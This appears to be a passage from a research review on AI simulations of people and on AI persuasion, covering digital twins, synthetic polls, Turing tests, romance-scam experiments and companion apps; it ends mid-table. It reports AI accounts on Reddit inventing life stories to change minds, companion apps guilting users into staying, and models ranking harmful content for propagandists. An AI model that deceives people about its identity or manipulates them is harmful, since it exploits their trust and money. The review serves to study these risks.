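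Park and colleagues checked for several of these distortions in their revised study. Like Peng's, their demographic twins resembled a simulation of no specific person more than they resembled the actual person, agreeing with the first 75% of the time and the second 61%. When the twins also drew on interviews and surveys, they agreed with the simulation of no specific person 64% of the time and with the actual person 73%. Across eight measures of distortion, the added information typically closed about half the gap between the demographic twins and real people, but it did not reduce excessive rationality.

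Much of the disagreement between the two teams probably comes from the questions they asked. Park's best twins predicted some answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, while Peng's were tested on subjects that the original 500 questions might not have covered. Park and colleagues caution that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting how someone exercises. Predicting how people will react to a new rumour or law is usually closer to Peng's test.

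### Why accuracy, correlation and averages differ

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and correlation with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so the two kinds of twin are equally accurate, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order, which gives them a higher correlation. Conversely, if nearly everyone answers 5 or 6, a model that always answers 5 will be accurate but will not show who differs from whom.

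How the correlation is calculated matters too. In the 2024 study, Park and colleagues calculated it across many questions for one person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across many people for one question. A twin can do well on Park's version partly by capturing which statements most people agree with. Peng's version is closer to measuring what a campaign or a fraudster wants to know, which is who is more likely to respond.

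Predicting a group's average is easier than predicting its members because some errors cancel out. Suppose each twin's error combines a bias shared by all the twins with an error specific to the person it simulates, which is as likely to be too high as too low. When predictions are averaged over n people, the person-specific error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If it is typically one point for an individual, it is about 0.03 points for the average of a thousand people. The shared bias stays the same however many twins are averaged.

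That bias was large in Peng's study, where the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers equate this to the error from asking only about ten real people, so a simulated poll of many thousands can be about as informative as a real poll of ten.

Comparing two messages can also remove much of the bias their ratings share. If twins are too enthusiastic about everything, they will overrate both messages, but the difference between the ratings may still be about right. So a simulation that is bad at estimating how many people support a policy can still be good at finding which leaflet would win more support for it.

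### Correcting the twins

In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to get useful predictions even from twins that copy individuals poorly. They took 500 users of a film-rating site and built a twin of each from the user's ratings of 250 films. The twins then rated another 250 films, most of which the real users had also rated. The researchers hid the users' ratings of one film at a time and tried to predict them.

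Simply using each twin's rating as the prediction gave an average correlation of 0.349. The new method instead looked for patterns among the twins. If twins that rated one film highly also tended to rate the hidden film highly, the software learned this as a rule:

twins' rating of the hidden film ≈ f(twins' ratings of the other films)

It then applied the same rule f to the real users' ratings of the other films, which raised the correlation to 0.516. Putting those ratings into the twins' prompts instead raised it only to 0.406, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. The method adjusts for the different scales of twins and people, so a twin could overrate every film without making the prediction less accurate.

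Fan and colleagues also tried the method on the data behind Peng's twins. It improved the correlation by 11% to 417%, depending on how they had built the twins. A 417% improvement is possible only from a very low starting point, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.

This method requires many real answers from the same people. A shopping site, a social network or a government department may already have those answers, but a stranger with only a list of names does not.

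### Testing messages on a simulated audience

The evidence is strongest for using simulations to choose between messages. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of the material, then compared the responses across versions to predict each effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results.

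The economist Steve Bickley writes in a commentary that the predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. If one leaflet really raises support for a policy by 1 point and another by 2, the simulation might predict 2 and 4. Those predictions would mislead a researcher who needs to know whether either leaflet is worth printing, but a campaigner who only wants the better leaflet would choose correctly.

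Bickley describes how the researchers also studied misuse of this ability by testing whether GPT-4 could identify social-media content likely to reduce people's intention to be vaccinated against COVID. The model may refuse to write anti-vaccination posts, but it could still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. Such a request can look just like ordinary market research. Open models also predicted the experiments well, and someone who runs one privately doesn't need any company's permission.

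This test shows that the ranking works on existing material. The concern that it could be used in a live disinformation campaign is inferred from that result. The benefit to a propagandist is also limited, because the pooled guesses of human forecasters were about as accurate. A simulation mostly saves time and money and keeps the plan secret. A fraudster who sends thousands of text messages can count the replies, which is a better test than any simulation. A simulated audience is more valuable to someone who has only one chance, such as a person releasing a false story the night before an election, or to someone whose failed trials would alert the authorities.

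Simulated victims may also be harder to fool than real ones. Peng's twins were better informed and more rational than the people they copied, and Park's richer interviews did not fix this. A swindler who rehearsed on such twins might discard a trick that would have worked on a tired or frightened person.

Commercial use is well established. Besides the work by CVS and Gallup, Peng and colleagues note a growing number of synthetic-data companies valued at around $1 billion. However, the communications consultancy maslansky + partners warns in *Your Synthetic Audience Looks and Sounds Like Your Consumer* (2026) that testing messages on synthetic audiences is probably giving users false confidence. The consultancy has an interest in saying so because it has its own ways of testing messages, but the inflated effects in Ashokkumar's study support the warning.

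### Finding the people most likely to respond

Picking out persuadable individuals is harder than picking a message. Peng's correlation of 0.2 gives some idea of how well an operator could identify such people. If both the predictions and the real answers follow a bell curve, about 17% of the people the twins place in the top tenth really belong there, compared with 10% of people chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.5, roughly what Fan and colleagues achieved for films, the share would be about 32%.

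Whether 17% is useful depends on how much a wrong prediction matters. A fraudster making a thousand calls would gain considerably by reaching 170 promising victims instead of 100, but a forecast this weak is of very little use to someone who wants to recruit one particular official as a spy.

These figures probably overstate how well the twins could identify persuadable people, because they measure only how well the twins predict answers to questions. To find persuadable people, an operator must predict how much a message would change each person's mind. Nobody can check that prediction directly for one individual, because the same person cannot both see the message and not see it. The twins' correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where people want to make a good impression, and political persuasion often involves both.

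An operator may not need twins for this job. Peng and colleagues compared them with a conventional statistical model that learned from some participants' answers to a question and then predicted the other participants' answers. The conventional model matched the twins' correlation after training on about 180 people, so twins save an operator roughly the cost of a small survey. Even after training on 650 people, the conventional model's correlation stayed below 0.29, which suggests that 500 answers about a person's character and abilities do not determine much of how that person will answer a new question.

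### Predicting how a minority will respond

The deportation model that Luo and colleagues imagine would have to predict accurately how immigrants behave when the state is pursuing them. Current simulations do several parts of this poorly.

Simulations are often less accurate for minorities. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also report that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. The two studies disagree about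 Republicans, perhaps because Smith and colleagues predicted opinions while Ashokkumar and colleagues predicted the effects of messages. Both studies give reason to doubt forecasts about Black Americans.

Interviews do not reliably reduce the differences in accuracy between racial groups. The 2024 version of Park's study reported that they did, but in the 2026 revision, the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted racial groups was larger for interview twins (3.6 percentage points) than for demographic twins (1.8). Both gaps are small, but the reversal shows that a result about fairness can depend on the model.

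Enforcement also depends on what people do, and Park's twins could not predict individual choices even in simple games with a little money at stake. People who might lose their homes have much stronger reasons to act differently from what they would tell an interviewer. Immigrants without legal status have good reason to avoid interviews entirely.

Simulations built from records of behaviour could predict people better than those built from interviews. Park and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model accurately predicted a person's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, collected with consent. A police force with access to phone locations, payments and messages might build something similar without consent. If such records work as well for predicting movements and hiding places as they did for computer use, the weakness of interview-based twins would do little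 to protect immigrants.

An inaccurate model can hurt a minority too. Suppose a simulation exaggerates how angry a group is about a police operation and makes the anger look nearly universal. Officials who believe it may send more officers, treat peaceful residents as hostile and provoke clashes that seem to confirm the model's prediction.

### Copying one person without consent

Reid McIlroy-Young and four co-authors use the term "mimetic model" for a digital twin that can predict its target's decisions in new situations. McIlroy-Young explains in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* that the idea grew out of research on chess. The team had built models that predicted individual players' moves, but when preparing to release them, found no guidance on how to do so responsibly. Someone could learn to beat a player by practising against the model of that player. Removing the player's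 name would not fully solve the problem, because a model that plays like a particular person can never be completely anonymous.

Someone with a good copy of another person could rehearse a conversation in the same way, trying out an argument many times, finding out which subjects to avoid and learning how to steer the discussion. McIlroy-Young notes that this might help someone prepare for a job interview or a date, but also convince people of things they would not normally believe. The person who was copied would have the real conversation only once and might never know about the practice.

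The article's example of a convincing copy is a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, built with his permission on GPT-3, a much older language model. Participants tried to pick Dennett's real answer from a set that included four by the model. On average, they were right 1.2 times out of five, compared with 1 for guessing. Experts on Dennett's work were right about half the time. The model learned from his published writings, so others could copy many people in the same way without their permission.

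However, fooling readers is easier than predicting what someone would say. The participants judged whether an answer sounded like Dennett, and a plausible answer could still be one he would never have given. A copy used for rehearsal has to react as the target would, and Peng's results suggest it would often be wrong on an unfamiliar subject. A long record of similar decisions should help, so a chess player, or a negotiator whose old emails have leaked, may be easier to copy usefully than an ordinary person answering questions on any subject.

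Gathering enough material to simulate someone might not take long. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, the twins still matched 67.1% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for the full interview. Twins built from bullet-point summaries, which contained none of the person's own phrasing, matched 68.7%. The researchers do not publicly release the interviews or the twins, but a podcast appearance or a leaked set of messages could be as long as the shortened interviews. Such material would probably be less informative than part of an interview designed to cover a whole life.

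An employer could also copy its staff. In one of McIlroy-Young's scenarios, a tutoring company requires its tutors to let it model them from their emails, so that the copies can reply when the tutors are unavailable. A clumsy copy would damage a tutor's reputation with clients, while a very good one would make the tutor easier to replace, and clients might compare the tutor's short replies with the model's long, attentive ones. The tutors' consent means little if they would lose their jobs by refusing.

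### When people believe a simulation that is wrong

A simulated survey looks much like a real one. It gives percentages by age and party and can include realistic quotations. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults questions submitted by people in the polling and market research industries, and had a language model answer as the same adults based on their demographic traits. The simulated answers did not reproduce the real patterns on either political or other subjects. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in this result, but Pew's study reached a similar one.

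Errors of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes a forecast, such as the number of votes a candidate will receive, from a measurement, such as the share of likely voters who support the candidate today. Anyone can check the forecast once the votes are counted. But if a simulation has replaced the poll, nobody has asked voters what they think today, so there is nothing to check the simulated figure against.

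The direction of the errors also matters, because they can harm the people the simulation is supposed to represent. Peng's twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than real people did and saw online targeting as less of a privacy intrusion. A company that tested such products only on twins would overestimate public acceptance of them. A consumer agency could make a similar mistake with hidden charges, because twins that already know about a fee are poor stand-ins for customers who will overlook it.

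Experience with real people may not help users spot these errors. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the average results of five experiments for both people and twins. Their predictions were generally less accurate for the twins. The treatment's effect on people fell within the range of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but its effect on twins fell outside the range in three.

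A dishonest operator could exploit this unreliability. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia, reports that richer descriptions of simulated people made their answers more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean when they used interviews and surveys from real people, so the bias is avoidable. But someone who wants a certain result could keep changing the descriptions until the simulated answers support it. Bickley reports critics' concern that presenting simulations as real public opinion would undermine trust. Such a false poll could mislead readers even if the simulation predicts no one correctly, as long as they believe it surveyed real people.

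## What can a simulated person do to the people it talks with?

A simulation that predicts its target badly can still hold a convincing conversation, because the person talking with it rarely knows what the target would really have said. That person may mistake the simulation for a human, trust it with money, grow attached to it or change an opinion because of it. Each of these effects has good and bad uses, and researchers have run experiments on all of them.

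### Passing as human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran this test with nearly 500 people. Each judge chatted with a real person and a language model side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

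When GPT-4.5 was given a prompt describing a character and a way of writing, judges identified it as the human, over the real person, 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, scored 56% with the same prompt, which is not statistically different from chance. Without the character description, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%. ELIZA, a 1960s program scripted to act as a therapist, scored 23%. Models also passed the test in a separate round with 15-minute conversations.

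A score of 73% means GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Bergen thinks it won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, rather than by showing how much it knew. The judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger usually isn't looking for a machine, so the test may understate how easily a model can pass as human in ordinary life.

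Bergen observes that the models were better at seeming human than at working out how to do so on their own. This limitation offers little protection, because anyone can copy a prompt that works.

Live video is a newer and less well-tested case. On 1 October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced a model that sees and hears a caller and answers with a moving face and a voice. In most earlier systems, one program transcribed the caller's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and other programs turned the reply into sound and pictures. Each step added delay and lost information such as tone and expression. Tavus' *Griffin* describes a single model that does all of this at once and can listen while it talks. In the company's own study, after a one-minute call, 48% of people thought they had talked with a real person. No earlier system, including the company's own, had exceeded 2%.

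Griffin's 48% is not comparable with GPT-4.5's 73%. Jones and Bergen's judges could compare the model with a real person, while Griffin's figure is the share of callers who believed their only partner was human. A one-minute call might be long enough for a fake relative to ask for help, but it is little evidence of whether Griffin could keep up the pretence through a job interview. So far, only selected testers can use a smaller version, Griffin-Lite.

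Lifelike video has good uses. Tavus lists among its customers a service that has given more than 100,000 users mock job interviews, and another that makes daily check-in calls to older people living alone. Both probably work better with a face that reacts at the right moment, but users don't need to believe that the face belongs to a real person. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts that human-like behaviour can sometimes help, but he cannot think of a legitimate situation in which people should be unable to tell an avatar from a person, and he wants avatars that can pass for people forbidden.

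Some evidence suggests that a bot can be useful without pretending to be human. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot widened the range of arguments people made even when it was labelled as AI.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The person who posted can award a "delta" to any comment that changed or seriously challenged their view. The researchers did not tell the users or the moderators about the accounts, so the users had not agreed to take part.

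The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. For some comments, the researchers had software guess the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, and the model tailored its argument to those guesses. These comments succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments written without any personal information and about 3% for human commenters. The 137 deltas amount to only 8% of the comments posted, so the team must have calculated its success rates on a smaller set.

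The comparison with humans favours the AI in another way. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) explains that the software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and a second model picked the best one, whereas few people on a forum write that many drafts.

The accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another to have been a surrogate mother. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a painful experience. About 65% appealed to personal experience as a reason to believe the argument, while only 4% cited formal qualifications. Appealing to experience makes sense in a forum of strangers, because readers can hardly ask for proof of a trauma the way they can ask for a source.

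The released comments are not labelled with the method or model that produced them, so people outside the team cannot easily separate the effect of a false life story from the effect of a good argument. A delta is also weak evidence of a changed mind, because users come to this forum to hear opposing arguments and nobody checked what they believed a month later.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a note to the moderators in which the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's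 chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the team decided not to publish.

Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised a different concern, about harm to the forum itself. Members who start to suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part, even if no bot persuades them of anything.

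### Trust and money

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text message for weeks, then introduces a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams. Most were trafficking victims whom criminal gangs had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The researchers divide the scam into three stages. Workers first send many messages to find promising victims, then build trust, and finally hand the victim to a senior colleague who takes the money.

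In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages of the scam, which consist almost entirely of text conversation. The workers followed scripts and played invented characters. One survivor described training in how to give the victim "emotional value", which included lessons on a personality test. The gangs had made simulating a loving partner routine work before language models were good enough to do it. Former workers told researchers that the gangs already used such models widely, including for translation.

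Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could take over the second stage. They told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people for a week, but one of the two was a language model imitating the way people text. By the end, participants trusted the model more than the human, and they complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's.

With 22 participants, those percentages correspond to roughly ten and four people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Agreeing to a request in a study is also very different from sending one's savings to a stranger. Still, the study shows that a model can keep up a friendship for seven days with someone who doesn't suspect they are talking to a model, which a five-minute Turing test cannot show. Automation would also make the gangs harder to stop, since police can't raid software the way they raid a building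 full of workers. It might reduce the demand for trafficked workers while increasing the number of victims the gangs can reach.

Larger experiments have tested AI-made sales material instead of long conversations. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes a trial in which more than 2,000 Canadians divided an imaginary $10,000 among six investments on a simulated social-media site. The six included legitimate investments, ordinary scams, and scams that the researchers had improved with AI. Participants put 22% more into the improved scams than into the ordinary ones, according to the commission's *OSC research finds AI-enhanced scams pose significant risk to investors*. People are probably less careful with imaginary money, but this applies to both kinds of scam, so the difference between them is more believable than the amounts. In Google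 DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants could risk a small real bonus.

Impersonating a specific person can succeed with much less conversation. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all fakes. The fakes mainly had to look like the real people and give an instruction. Police said the fraudsters had built them from existing recordings of those people.

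The same kind of model can protect people's money. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven language models with 1,201 people in the role of financial adviser. The investments ranged from legitimate to plainly fraudulent. The investors were already keen on them and sometimes pressed the adviser to agree. Even without pressure, human advisers endorsed the fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while the models never did. Under pressure, human advisers held back warnings two to four times as often as the models did.

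This result is surprising, since training often makes assistants too eager to please. However, the models in the study were trying to help the investor, whereas the operator in the romance experiment had told the model to deceive. A model's honesty as an adviser therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be honest when a fraudster is giving it instructions.

### Attachment

A romance scam depends on the victim becoming attached to someone who does not exist. Ordinary assistants already do some things that encourage such attachment. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) found that all the systems it tested showed relationship-building behaviour during conversations, most of all when the user wanted company.

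An operator can turn this tendency up or down. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used steering to set how strongly a model sought a relationship, then randomly assigned people to different settings. Their trials involved 3,532 people and included a month of repeated conversations. People liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions best and became most attached to them. The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health, even though many had grown attached to the model.

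This suggests that an operator who wants to keep users coming back should avoid making the model gush. The version that creates the most attachment may seem just warm and attentive, so users or regulators would find it hard to recognise as a problem.

Some companion apps use emotional manipulation to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies pressured the user to stay, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. The tactics also made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may prolong conversations but eventually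 lose customers. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellbeing, did not use these tactics.

Attachment can also help people. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to a waiting list or to four weeks with Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, significantly more than among those on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

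Therapists consider this bond part of the treatment, since people who trust a therapist are more willing to talk and to follow advice. Because the trial compared treatment only with a waiting list, we cannot tell whether patients benefited from the bond, the therapeutic techniques or just the attention. The trial also had safeguards that companion apps lack. Clinicians helped write the training material, staff monitored the conversations, and the goal was to treat patients rather than retain customers.

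### Changing minds

The largest body of experiments concerns opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, each participant rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

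The AI moved opinion by about 14 points, more than any of the human groups. Ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 6.9, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2. The most persuasive humans were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, received about eight hours' pay for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and they moved opinion by 8.3 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal beforehand, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups.

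Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate condition, they slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Shift in opinion (points) |
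|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 second | about 14 |

Coaching made little difference, but the restrictions removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. A good debater and a good model seem to be about equally persuasive when their messages are the same length, but the model gets through far more material in 14 minutes.

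In the fourth study, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a small donation achieves. However, giving away pennies from a bonus is much easier than giving away £50 of one's own money. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

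The effect on opinions faded too, but less completely. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Persuasion of this kind can correct false beliefs. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The reduction was still there two months later, and few earlier attempts had worked nearly as well. But an operator only has to change which side the model argues for to spread false beliefs instead. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work, also led by Costello, in which language models persuaded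 people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check the persuaders' factual claims and found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so a participant's chance of coming away better informed depended mainly on which model they got.

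### How much depends on seeming human?

In the political experiments, seeming human did little to make the AI persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write like a debater, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it became less persuasive. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned from it fell by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

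The number of factual claims explains the results much better. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across the 13 groups of conversations in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any difference between AI and human persuaders.

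This evidence is limited because group averages produce tidier patterns than individual conversations do, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself. The slowed AI also changed in several ways at once, so a more human manner may have helped slightly but been far outweighed by the loss of information. Still, it would be hard to argue from these results that human-likeness was the main cause. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

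Tailoring the message to the listener also seems to matter less than many people feared. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 models. The conversations moved opinion by around 10 points on average. Including more facts increased the effect, but adapting to the person's attitudes and demographic background added very little. The Zurich team found much the same on Reddit, where personal information raised the success rate by one percentage point.

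However, Jaidka and Ahmed cite an experiment in which a model given information about its debate opponent changed more minds than human debaters did, and lost much of that advantage without the information. Using a few demographic facts is also a crude form of personalisation. A companion app could draw on a year of conversations about someone's divorce, debts and quarrels, and these experiments did not test a model with that kind of information.

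Passing as human matters much more when the argument depends on who is speaking. An account of surviving sexual assault is worthless as evidence if software invented it, whereas a statistic about sexual assault is equally true whoever quotes it. A lonely person may send money to a partner they believe is real but would have no reason to send it to a program. Restricting fake identities would therefore reduce fraud and false testimony more than political persuasion, which a model can carry out while identified as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

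The same reasoning suggests that realistic video will help scammers more than campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging, but a convincing face could determine whether a scammer can pass as a victim's daughter.

### From the laboratory to the world

Participants in these experiments were paid to read what the AI wrote. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them afterwards. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, a campaign with $1 million would persuade 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That gain could decide a close local election, but it is well below the threefold advantage in the donation study.

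If one adult in 20 had a conversation like those in Hackenburg's experiments, and only 1.9 points of the effect remained months later, the average opinion of all adults would have moved by about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. To do more, an operator would have to reach many more people or talk with the same people repeatedly.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether repeated covert persuasion changes opinions. They had 3,160 people use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, and most people do not often discuss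 economic policy with a chatbot. The result is therefore reassuring about assistants that slip in an occasional political remark, but less so about subjects that users raise every day, such as relationships or health.

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, also doubts that the laboratory results hold in the real world. He rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, despite its wins over professionals in experiments. He disagrees with Hackenburg and colleagues partly because he defines persuasion more broadly. They measured the effect of one conversation, while he includes building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what whole groups take for granted. If AI were already better than professionals at all of this, he would expect to see more of its effects in the world.

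But Linch also suggests that experiments might understate the danger because ethical researchers don't let their models lie freely. In an OpenAI test, human raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of those from r/ChangeMyView. The Zurich accounts, which used invented life stories, reached about the 98th percentile on the forum itself. This comparison is the best available hint of what a dishonest operator could do, but lying may explain only part of the gap, since the two tests measured success differently and the Zurich team picked the best of 16 drafts.

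In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents describe a system that collects information on individuals, builds psychological profiles of them and creates AI personas to talk with them. The company had compiled profiles of members of the US Congress, and the documents link its work to Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy disputed the account. The documents show that the company had made a serious start on combining nearly everything this technology offers, but they are not evidence that the system changed anyone's mind, and internal papers may exaggerate what a company's product can do.

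Other cases are similarly hard to judge. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports from 2024 of covert campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent personas but failed to attract much of an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert operations have since reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Successful operations may go undiscovered, so the lack of visible successes is weaker evidence that such operations don't work than it first appears.

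The shortage of attention protects people from some uses more than others. A political campaign has to reach many people who would rather do something else, and it gains little from each. A romance scammer can profit from one victim among thousands of people contacted, and that victim will willingly give weeks of attention. Companion apps have their users' attention from the start. Simon's argument is therefore most convincing for elections and much less so for fraud and dependence, where the harm to each victim can be severe even if public opinion doesn't change.

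## Why might the useful and harmful capabilities be inseparable?

The researchers who tested romance scams and the clinicians behind Therabot both used a language model to win people's trust. According to the inseparability claim, this overlap is unavoidable because a system good enough for the beneficial uses of human simulation is also good enough for the harmful ones. Luo and colleagues make this claim about policy simulations, writing that their value "cannot be separated from their misuse potential". In their examples, the good and bad cases use the same technology but differ in the balance of power between the institution using the simulation and the people it simulates.

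The claim that useful and harmful capabilities are inseparable is more plausible for some pairs of uses than others. If a simulation can predict replies to texts and is accurate enough for a ministry to forecast how many families will take up a new benefit, it is probably also accurate enough for a fraudster sending thousands of texts. But a simulation good enough to pick the better of two leaflets could still be useless for recruiting one particular official as a spy.

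### The argument in symbols

Suppose a simulation M predicts how a person x will respond to a message m. It gives a probability for each possible response r, written M(r | m, x), which means the probability of r if x receives m. An operator can then calculate how good each message is:

value of m = Σ M(r | m, x) × V(r)

V(r) is how much the operator wants response r, and Σ means adding up the results for all possible responses. The operator sends the message with the highest total.

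A pharmacist's V assigns a high value to responses that serve the patient's own ends, such as staying well, while a swindler's V assigns a high value to the person sending money. Both use the same M to predict the person's responses, and making M more accurate generally helps both of them choose what to do. M contains no deceit that a developer could remove. The swindler's job is easier in one respect, because the swindler knows from the start what response to seek, while the pharmacist must also find out what is good for the patient, which M does not show.

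An invented example shows what this argument assumes. A pharmacy simulates Rosa, a patient who has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets, and tests three messages on the simulation. One explains what the tablets do, one comes from a nurse she knows, and one warns that her prescription will lapse on Friday. A swindler obtains the results and uses a message in one of the same three styles to try to get Rosa to transfer her savings to a "safer" account. The table gives each message's chance of success with two versions of Rosa, who react alike to messages about medicine but differently to messages about money.

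| Style of message | "Take your medicine" (both versions) | "Transfer your savings" (trusting Rosa) | "Transfer your savings" (forewarned Rosa) |
|---|---|---|---|
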